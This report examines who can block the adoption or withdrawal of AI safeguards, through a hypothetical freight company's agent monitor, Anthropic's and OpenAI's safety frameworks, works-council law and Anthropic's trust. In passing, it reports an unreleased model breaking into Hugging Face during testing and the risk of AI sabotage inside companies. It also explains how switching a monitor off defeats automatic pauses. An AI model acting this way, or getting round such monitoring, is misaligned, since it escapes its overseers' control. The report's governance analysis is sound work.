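# Veto Rights over Adopting and Withdrawing AI Safeguards

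## What an asymmetric veto over safeguards is

An AI safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from an AI system. Examples include a log of what the system does, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into safe and unsafe) used to block unsafe requests, and a limit on who may use the system. Someone has to approve a safeguard before it goes into operation, and someone later decides whether to keep it. An asymmetric veto lets a party block one of these decisions but not the other. The term has no established literature, but such vetoes appear in company policies, in the powers of boards and in law.

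Suppose a freight company uses AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own) to rebook shipments and pay small refunds. Its security team wants a monitor, which is software that logs every action an agent takes and scans the log for trouble, such as a refund to an unknown account or a customer file sent to an outside address. Four parties must agree first. The product team worries about delay, the legal team about creating records that a court could demand, and the privacy team about the people whose messages end up in the log. The fourth party is the company's largest customer, whose contract lets it refuse new uses of its data. All four agree after five months.

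One operations manager can switch the monitor off by changing one setting. In a busy week the monitor raises a run of false alarms, the manager turns it off, and nobody has the power to object. The company treats switching it back on as a new adoption, so a pause meant to last a week will continue until all four parties agree again.

People can want a veto over safeguards in good faith, because safeguards have drawbacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and that action against suspected misuse can get in the way of useful safety research. The people affected by these drawbacks want a say before a safeguard starts, and the people who keep a service running want a quick way to stop one that misfires.

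### Release, adoption and withdrawal

Release means making a model available to users, inside or outside the company. (Companies usually call this "deployment", but people deploy safeguards too.) Adoption means putting a safeguard into operation. Withdrawal means removing, weakening or narrowing a safeguard that is in operation, so a manager who leaves the monitor running but has it scan only one action in a hundred has withdrawn most of it. A release veto, adoption veto or withdrawal veto is the power to stop the corresponding decision.

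A board with a strong veto over releases may still be unable to stop a company from withdrawing a safeguard later. Suppose the freight company has a release board, and the board refuses to let the agents start work until the monitor is running. The company adopts the monitor, and the board approves the release. Three months later, the manager turns the monitor off. The agents are already at work and no release is pending, so the manager doesn't need the board's approval. The board still has some leverage because it can refuse to release the next version of the agents.

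Real release rules can leave the same gap. Amazon's framework bars public release of a model unless safeguards are applied, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. On its own, that condition applies only at release. A release veto needs a further rule to cover the later withdrawal of a safeguard. The board could approve the agents only for as long as the monitor runs, or the company could treat the loss of the monitor as a new release that needs fresh approval. OpenAI's framework is close to the second arrangement because it covers some significant changes in the conditions under which an existing model runs.

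### Who can block what

For any one party and any one safeguard there are four possibilities.

| | Can block withdrawal | Cannot block withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Can block adoption | Symmetric veto: a safety committee that must approve both switching the monitor on and switching it off | Asymmetric veto: the freight company's privacy team |
| Cannot block adoption | Reverse asymmetric veto: a security chief who must approve the removal of any control, though any engineer may add one | No veto: the engineer who built the monitor |

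The table classifies individual parties, but an organisation contains several. At the freight company, four parties can veto adoption and none can veto withdrawal, so the arrangement as a whole is lopsided. Another company might let four departments veto adoption and four different departments veto withdrawal. All eight vetoes would be asymmetric, yet the safeguard would be about as hard to remove as it was to install. The number of vetoes on each side is therefore a better guide to whether a safeguard will be adopted and kept than the position of any single party.

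Labour law provides a real example of the top right cell. In Germany, employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace, and the employer needs the council's agreement on certain subjects. These include the introduction of monitoring devices and software, according to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration board decides, so the veto is not absolute. Under German case law, equipment need only be *suitable* for monitoring staff for the council's right to apply, according to *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a note by the law firm Noerr. A log of what AI agents do often also records what the employees who instruct them do, so the council's right would probably cover the freight company's monitor.

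Germany's Federal Labour Court described this right in 1989 as a defence against the introduction of monitoring, and held that a council cannot use it to demand monitoring. A regional court in Hamm disagreed in 2021 and let a council press for electronic time recording. The Federal Labour Court reversed that decision on the narrower ground that statute already obliges employers to record working hours, so a council cannot force a decision on whether to record them (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2022). If the right is purely defensive, a council cannot use it to stop an employer from switching monitoring off. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, but it puts the council in the same position as the freight company's privacy team. Austria similarly requires an employer to get the works council's consent before introducing control systems that affect human dignity (Eurofound, *Austria*, 2023).

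The German example also shows why an adoption veto is not a defect in itself. The software that guards against the agents also intrudes on the staff, and the council is protecting employees from that surveillance. From the employees' side, a rule that makes the software hard to introduce is working as intended.

In the reverse asymmetry, many people may add a protection but few may remove it. For example, any engineer at the freight company might be allowed to add an address to the list of places the agents may not send files, while only the security chief can delete one. The list then fills with blocks whose purpose nobody remembers, and agents fail at harmless tasks. Under the first arrangement, the more likely error is a missing protection.

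### Other ways to lose a safeguard

A company can end up with less protection by four routes, and a veto over one of them may not cover the others.

- Withdrawal: the manager switches the monitor off.
- Exemption: the monitor stays on but skips the largest customer's shipments.
- Lapse: the company moves its agents to a new model and nobody connects the monitor to it.
- Rule change: the company deletes the sentence in its security policy that requires monitoring, while the monitor itself keeps running.

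An exemption can be so broad that it has nearly the same effect as withdrawing the safeguard. If the largest customer accounts for nine tenths of the shipments, exempting that customer leaves the monitor checking only the remaining tenth, even though a manager could truthfully report that it is still on.

A lapse is awkward for any system of vetoes because there may be no decision to veto. In an example from outside AI governance, a temporary exception to the European Union's privacy rules allowed messaging and webmail providers to scan private communications for child sexual abuse material. The European Commission proposed extending the exception to April 2028, but Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. After talks on an extension failed, the exception expired on 3 April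 2026, as reported in Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. It ended without a vote to repeal it because its supporters had to win a vote to keep it. On 9 July, Parliament adopted a position on a new temporary exception, recorded in the Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026). An expiry date turns an adoption veto into a power to end the safeguard, because whoever can block the renewal can let the safeguard lapse.

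A rule change alters the text that requires a safeguard but may leave the safeguard itself in place, at least for a while. Such changes are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of several developers' policies and coded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or added. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

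That figure counts weakened commitments, not withdrawn safeguards. Many of the commitments concern testing and disclosure, and a company can drop a promise while keeping the practice. The coding rules also raise the share somewhat, since a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. A weaker rule does remove an obstacle to withdrawal, because a manager can switch off a monitor without breaking any rule once the policy no longer requires it.

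### Four strengths of power

People often say that a body "oversees" a safeguard, which can mean several things. Suppose the freight company's manager wants to turn the monitor off. If the security chief has a veto, she can keep it on by refusing her consent. If she has a right to consultation, the manager must hear her out before deciding but may then go ahead anyway. If she has a right to notification, the manager must tell her, possibly after the fact. Disclosure is weaker still for her, since the company owes its account to the public and she learns of the decision along with everyone else.

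All four appear in the rules that METR collected. Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, requires its board's approval to raise the test score that triggers its fuller safety checks, which amounts to a veto. Anthropic's policy, in the version quoted there, had the board approve changes "in consultation with" the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days. A California statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days. These powers all concern the text of a framework, so none automatically applies when someone switches off a monitor.

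The weaker powers still have some force. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, certain EU member states require employers to notify and consult works councils before introducing employee monitoring. Consultation takes time and gives opponents a chance to organise. Disclosure can alert customers and regulators who have powers of their own, provided the company tells them what changed. Zhu distinguishes between a justification, which explains why a company revised its policy, and a list of the changes. A reader given only the justification may not know which protection was removed.

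A veto is only as effective as the controls that enforce it. If the manager's account can still change the setting without a second person's approval, the security chief has a veto on paper but can't hold the manager to it.

### Safety frameworks

Much of the evidence about AI safeguards comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for assessing severe risks from their models and choosing safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Most frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting promises if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully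 help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer tightens its security, restricts use of the model and monitors it in real time. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and measures against the misuse of released models in all twelve.

A framework may not bind its developer firmly. The thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), so two companies can claim similar commitments and act quite differently. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

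The if-then form also sets a trigger only for adding protection as models grow more capable, not for withdrawing it. A developer that wants a rule for withdrawal has to write one separately.

### Three candidate rules for withdrawal

A rule for withdrawing a safeguard could require a lighter review than adoption did, an equal one or a stricter one. The freight company already has the lightest version, in which one manager decides. A less extreme version would let the manager switch the monitor off at once but require a second person to confirm the decision within a few days. The advantage of a lighter review is that people can quickly switch off a safeguard that misfires.

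Under equal review, or a same-review rule, withdrawing a safeguard must pass the same review as adopting it. Product, legal, privacy and the large customer would all have to agree before the monitor was switched off, and any one of them could keep it on. The rule's effect depends on who the reviewers are, even though it sounds neutral. The freight company chose these four because a monitor might harm them, and none of them is responsible for considering what the agents might do without it, so all four might agree to switch it off in an afternoon. A same-review rule could instead require the same quality of evidence, in which case the manager would have to show that the agents were safe enough without the monitor.

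Stricter review puts the heavier burden on whoever wants less protection. The freight company might let the security team adopt a monitor on its own authority but require the board's consent to remove it. The most extreme version is a no-weakening rule, which forbids weakening any existing protection. Under that rule, the company could replace its monitor with a better one but could never turn it off without a replacement, even if adopting it had been a mistake.

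## What company safety frameworks say about withdrawing safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people who approve a release, but neither company's published framework names anyone who must approve withdrawing a safeguard afterwards. The framework could still apply to a manager who wanted to switch off a classifier, but only indirectly, through a duty to report the change or a review that starts if the change is big enough.

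This section compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. It also briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from its management. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews test results and safeguards before a release. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, makes the final decisions.

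| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve the Risk Report if the case leans heavily on comparison with rivals | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| Who decides that safeguards are adequate? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group assesses them; the chief executive or delegate decides |
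| Who may withdraw a safeguard? | Nobody named; the company must report noteworthy changes | Nobody named; a significant change can trigger a new review |
| Who may change the rules? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves in consultation with the trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or delegate decides; the board may reverse |
| What must the company publish? | Risk Reports that include noteworthy changes to safeguards; new policy text by the day it takes effect | Test results for major releases, with information on safeguards for the most capable models; an acknowledgement if it lowers requirements because of a rival |

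An outsider can't tell from these documents how many people must approve withdrawing a safeguard. The gap in the third row doesn't mean that any employee can turn a classifier off, because both companies restrict who can alter their systems, and a public framework need not list every permission.

Unlike the freight company, neither framework gives several departments a veto over adopting a safeguard. As written, OpenAI's framework would let the chief executive adopt one alone. If legal, product and privacy teams can each block a safeguard in practice, their power comes from ordinary internal procedures that the frameworks don't describe. The asymmetry in the published texts is instead that a release gets a formal review, while the later withdrawal of a safeguard that supported the release may not.

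### Anthropic's choice between keeping a safeguard and reporting its loss

Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. It can therefore withdraw the safeguard without breaking its promise, provided it reports the withdrawal.

A further sentence limits reductions in protection by stating that Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the level of risk. This is weaker than a ban on such changes, because a strong attempt can fail, and it does not cover temporary changes. Under the same rule, the freight company's manager could turn the monitor off for a week without having to try to limit the added risk, although the company would have to report the pause if it was noteworthy.

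Lighter treatment makes sense while engineers repair a safeguard. However, Anthropic sets no limit on how long a temporary change can last, so a pause like the freight company's could continue for a long time and still count as temporary.

The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so that officer probably decides whether a change is noteworthy, temporary or significant. The same officer approves releases and, with the chief executive, signs off the Risk Report that would disclose the change, which concentrates a lot of judgement in one office.

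The public may also learn of a withdrawal months after it happens. A Risk Report describes the company's position on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January that describes its safeguards as of 1 January, and withdraws one of them on 2 January. The next report might not appear until the end of July, nearly seven months after the withdrawal. The policy requires updates between reports only when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model or internally uses one that poses significantly greater risks, so withdrawing a safeguard from an existing model would not require one. Anthropic could still choose to announce the withdrawal sooner.

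People inside the company have a better chance of noticing a withdrawal. At least 200 employees receive the Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess the results, so a properly reported withdrawal would pass even if it was unwise. Under the policy, none of these people can stop a withdrawal.

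### The promise to "maintain or improve"

Anthropic makes a firmer promise about its safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and security controls. The details may change, but Anthropic promises to keep the measures at least as robust over time. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

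Read alone, this rule forbids weakening safeguards. Anthropic could not remove a classifier without an equally robust substitute, whereas the general rule would let it do so as long as it reported the loss.

The promise contains two standards. Anthropic commits to classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the first set it used for this purpose. It also commits to keeping its measures equally or more robust over time, so the minimum rises with each improvement. Suppose the initial classifiers stopped 90% of attacks and a later version stops 98%. Going back to 90% would meet the first standard but violate the second. The policy has no agreed test of robustness, so in a less clear case the company would have to judge for itself whether it had kept its promise.

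A footnote makes the promise to "maintain or improve" these protections less certain. The promise appears in a table column headed as the company's plan, and Anthropic explains in the footnote that the column summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents, and should not be read as "indicating any separate or additional plans". The nearest commitment elsewhere in the policy is the general rule, which lets the company report a change instead of avoiding it. On a strict reading, the firmer promise may therefore add nothing. The opposite reading is also reasonable, since Anthropic did write that it will maintain these protections and a related document may contain the full commitment. Anthropic could easily settle the matter by moving the promise into the body of the policy.

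Anthropic's framework protects monitoring of the company's own AI systems less than it protects the weapons classifiers. One of the dangers Anthropic plans for is that an AI system with wide access inside a company might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic plans to describe the systems' abilities, its monitoring practices and the overall risk in Risk Reports, but it does not promise to keep the monitoring at least as strong as it is now. The freight company's monitor would therefore fall under the weaker, general rule.

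### Exemptions for trusted users

Anthropic's list of protections against weapons misuse includes access controls for trusted users "with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic defines the safeguard to include these exemptions, so granting one does not by itself count as weakening it.

The company explained the idea in October 2024, in non-binding plans for these protections. Some work, such as safety testing, needs access that the standard safeguards would block. The plans, which appear in a log of updates (Anthropic, 2026), described a vetting process that would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. Vetting would be a "compensating control", meaning that the check on the partner would make up for the missing check on the request.

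Exempting a small number of well-vetted laboratories from the classifiers is sensible, but version 3.4 doesn't limit how many users may be exempt or name who approves them. The classifiers would remain as robust for everyone else however many users Anthropic exempted, but whether the protections as a whole were still as strong would depend on how well the exempt users were vetted. Outsiders would need figures on exempt users to judge this, and the policy doesn't require any.

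### OpenAI's review of significant changes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards planned for a release "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept the remaining risk.

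The group has no veto. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group, and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The group's position is closest to a qualified right to be consulted, because leadership can skip the consultation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, since the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the board can reverse only the decisions it knows about. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, though the framework does not require leadership to tell the committee each time someone withdraws a safeguard.

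Withdrawing a safeguard might involve the Safety Advisory Group again. The framework covers any significant change in the conditions under which an existing model runs, if the change means that the earlier report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let anyone run it) and adding significant features. All of these let people do more with the model. Removing a safeguard is not among the examples, but it fits the wording well. If a report relied on a classifier to show that a release was safe, the report no longer applies once the classifier is gone.

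A large withdrawal should therefore get a new review, but a gradual one might not, because no single step would look significant. For example, an engineer could lower a classifier's sensitivity slightly every month. Catching this would require comparing the current safeguards with the ones the group originally reviewed, and the framework doesn't specify that baseline.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say. This may be its most useful power over withdrawals, because it could plausibly use it to insist on reviewing any withdrawal that it knows about. The group still couldn't forbid the withdrawal, since the review would end with a recommendation that leadership is free to reject.

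OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. This commitment helps when attackers find a way past a classifier, but it applies less clearly when staff turn the classifier off on purpose, since nothing has malfunctioned.

The framework guards better against lapses. When a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI compiles a report on the safeguards for its release, even if most of them carry over from earlier releases, so the group has a chance to notice that nobody connected a monitor to the new model. For a model below the thresholds, the group sees test results and may recommend no further action, so a lapse could go unnoticed. The framework is weakest on minor updates, which OpenAI lists as covered only when they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. A model can lose a safeguard in a minor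 update without becoming more capable.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework link later changes to safeguards more directly to the standard for release. A model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a governance body finds its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) adequate. The company may update the safeguards after release to keep them adequate. If it withdrew a safeguard, the natural test would be whether the remaining ones still support the safety case.

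### A same-review rule in the security appendix

A security appendix in OpenAI's framework contains something close to a same-review rule. For models with High capability, meaning they could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, staff must formally authorise, document, test and approve all changes to systems, applications and infrastructure before putting them into effect. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and staff must be able to restore the previous state.

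Because the process applies to every modification, removing a control takes the same approvals as adding one. Similarly, Anthropic's 2024 plans called for its security team to review infrastructure changes, and for its controls on access to model weights to include authorisation by several people.

These rules exist mainly to prevent theft, tampering and mistakes. A misuse classifier is software, but it isn't clear that OpenAI would treat a change to one as a change to critical infrastructure. Reviewers might also check only that an authorised person requested the change and that it works as intended, not whether the model will be safe enough once it takes effect. Still, the practice shows that an AI company can treat additions and removals equally, at least for changes of this kind.

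### OpenAI's rule for lowering its requirements

OpenAI has one explicit rule for asking less of itself. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area. (Critical capability could open a route to severe harm that has no precedent.) OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and may adjust only if it meets these conditions:

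- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The argument behind the rule is about marginal risk, the risk one company adds to what already exists. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards turn away 95 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 90 of the 95 get help from it. If OpenAI dropped its safeguards, only five more people would get help.

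The argument depends on the figure of 90. The rival's model might be harder to use than OpenAI's, or the rival might withdraw it after a month. In either case, OpenAI's safeguards would still be stopping many people who had no good alternative. The first condition covers this in principle, but it relies on OpenAI's own estimate, made when the company has a commercial reason to want a low number.

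The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. It does prevent developers from repeatedly undercutting one another. If every developer followed the same rule, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful company, but none could use the rule to go below that level.

OpenAI makes no commitment to restore the old requirements if the rival later adds safeguards. The framework also sets no deadline for the public notice. However, the post that introduced it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists public acknowledgement among the things OpenAI would do "first", which suggests that people would learn of the adjustment before it took effect.

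Anthropic handles the same problem by bringing in more decision-makers. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision. OpenAI instead limits which decisions are allowed without changing who makes them, so a framework that combined the two approaches would be stricter than either.

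Competitors' safeguards can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its own. Anthropic will match or exceed competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying its own development and release if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Judging this requires a good deal of information about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough.

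### Changing the text

Anthropic protects its written policy better than the safeguards themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose an amendment, but the board must approve it in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Removing the words "maintain or improve" would therefore need a board decision, though the policy does not require one for removing a particular classifier.

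This helps more when a policy names specific controls, because nobody can then drop one without breaking or amending the policy. If the policy asks only for a strong argument that the risk is low, staff can change the controls and write a new argument. Anthropic has moved toward requiring such arguments because it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". That is a fair complaint in a fast-moving field, but the change means that fewer withdrawals will reach the board as policy amendments.

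Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a published safety goal less ambitious simply because it failed to meet the goal. The company may still lower a goal because its understanding of the risk has changed.

OpenAI uses the same process to change its Preparedness Framework as it does to decide on releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The person who can accept the remaining risk of a release can therefore also change the standard for judging it. A separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has its own rules for notifying directors and publishing material updates, though OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it released the compliance document in May.

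### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had also concluded that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

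If a model reaches the Critical level, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches that level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI posted on 1 September, rated Astra Critical and discussed the safeguards required. The post still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI released Astra two days after the post, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

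An expectation is weaker than a commitment, so a release before the update would not in itself break the framework. Where the new standard is written matters more for withdrawal. If OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards only in a post or an internal document, the framework's procedure for rule changes may not protect them, because the company could change the standard without changing the framework's text.

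OpenAI also now requires monitoring by classifiers when it uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, on its most capable models. Constantin describes classifiers that sample every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add roughly 20% to computing needs. People will be tempted to relax this safeguard when computing power is short, so the new framework would be a good place to name who may do so.

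OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines call for several senior managers to review the safety case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. This would give them much more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release.

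A training veto could also deter withdrawals. If the safety case for a run relies on a monitor and someone removes it, a manager could refuse to let the run continue. Under the guidelines, training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This would work if staff ignored the monitor's alerts, but not if they switched the monitor off, because it would then send no alerts. OpenAI could fix this by having training pause whenever the monitor stops reporting.

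### Where loosening is harder than tightening

Under OpenAI's framework, if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should work with leadership on an immediate response. The framework has no similar fast track for relaxing a safeguard, a small asymmetry that makes protection quicker to add than to remove.

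Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI model to behave and provides a clearer example. Users, and the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust some of its default behaviour, but Claude should apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behaviour than to requests to be more careful. Suppose a message in a chat claims to come from the business that runs the service, and Claude can't verify this. Claude can follow an instruction to stop swearing, because it would do the same for any user, but it needs better evidence that the message came from the business before it drops a safety restriction.

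Claude's constitution applies more scrutiny to requests for less caution because wrongly accepting one could help someone do harm, while wrongly accepting a request for more caution makes Claude somewhat less useful. An impostor also has more to gain from asking for less caution. Much the same reasoning applies to a manager who wants to turn off a monitor, but the constitution governs Claude's conduct, not the company's internal approvals. For Anthropic's own managers, the closest general counterpart is the "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

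## What boards and trustees can block

A board of directors has more power over safeguards than any safety framework gives it. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and Delaware law puts a corporation's affairs under its board's direction. The board could therefore order the chief executive to keep a classifier running, and dismiss one who refused. But a board meets only occasionally and relies on management for most of its information, and neither company's framework requires management to tell the board before withdrawing a safeguard.

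A board or group of trustees can stop a company from withdrawing a safeguard from a model that customers already use only if it learns of the plan in time and has the authority to refuse.

| Body | Could it block a release? | Could it block a withdrawal after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by instructing management | Yes, by the same means, if it hears in time |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if the case for going ahead leans heavily on comparison with rivals | Not directly; it could replace directors |
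| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Probably, by ordering the company to restore the safeguard |
| Deployment Safety Board (OpenAI and Microsoft, historical) | Yes, for the most capable models | Only if the companies treated the change as a new release |

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust that the company created to select and remove some of its directors. The trust is independent, and its five members have no financial stake in Anthropic. It is legally a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority over time or as Anthropic raised more money. By October 2026,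 when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public listing, the trust could elect and remove a majority of the board.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trusttrustees' seats were filled that month. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two are Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

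None of them has a say over a particular classifier. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a withdrawal, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would act. That might work if management kept weakening safeguards over a year, but it is far too slow to stop a single change to a setting.

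A vacancy can also end the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (by the pseudonymous writer loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. If the board had split along those lines over a safeguard, the chief executive's side would have won. Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them, so this is the worst case for the trust.

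The trust has a right to advance notice of certain decisions, and loops gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's charter, found that the trust would get five calendar days to intervene before a sale of stock carrying half the votes or more. The notice is presumably meant to let trustees act through their directors before a decision takes effect. Withdrawing a safeguard is not among these examples, but Anthropic could add it to the decisions that require notice. Five days' warning before the company withdrew any safeguard described in a Risk Report would give the trustees time they don't have now to call the directors.

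### Who can overrule the trust

Directors elected by the trust can resist management only while the trust itself is secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. The commentary on the charter was more reassuring on one point, finding that Anthropic cannot disempower the holder of Class T stock while that stock exists. This special class of stock gives the trust its power and lasts until the trust agrees to convert it.

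This protects the trust from a change to the charter, but stockholders may be able to override the trust another way. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, most of their power over the trust probably comes from the separate trust agreement, which was not public. loops also concluded that any mechanism for stockholders to override the trust must be in the agreement, because the charter as amended in September 2026 contains none.

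Voting rights will also change under the prospectus. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Other employees will get Class E stock, which votes only on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the founders. If the trust's directors blocked one of his decisions, their position would depend partly on whether his co-founders and staff sided with him.

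If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That concern is fair, particularly for withdrawals, because trustees could be able to judge whether a chief executive is being honest and still be unable to tell whether a new classifier is as strong as the old one.

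### What the trust gained in April 2026

Anthropic's safety policy already gave the trust a consultative role in rule changes. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requires Anthropic to get the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. It also made regular briefings for the trustees a formal requirement.

If a Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic had withdrawn a classifier, the trustees could ask for an outside review of that section alone, in public or in private. The reviewers could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company could redact their copy only for legal reasons. Anthropic would ask them to comment within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning and on ways to reduce the risk further. A critical review would put real pressure on the company to restore the classifier. Unless the trustees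 had heard of the plan in a briefing, though, the review could not prevent the withdrawal, because the classifier would already be off when they read about it.

The trustees can veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers, but this power does not extend to safeguards. If scrutiny is requested, Anthropic cannot pick a reviewer whom the trustees distrust.

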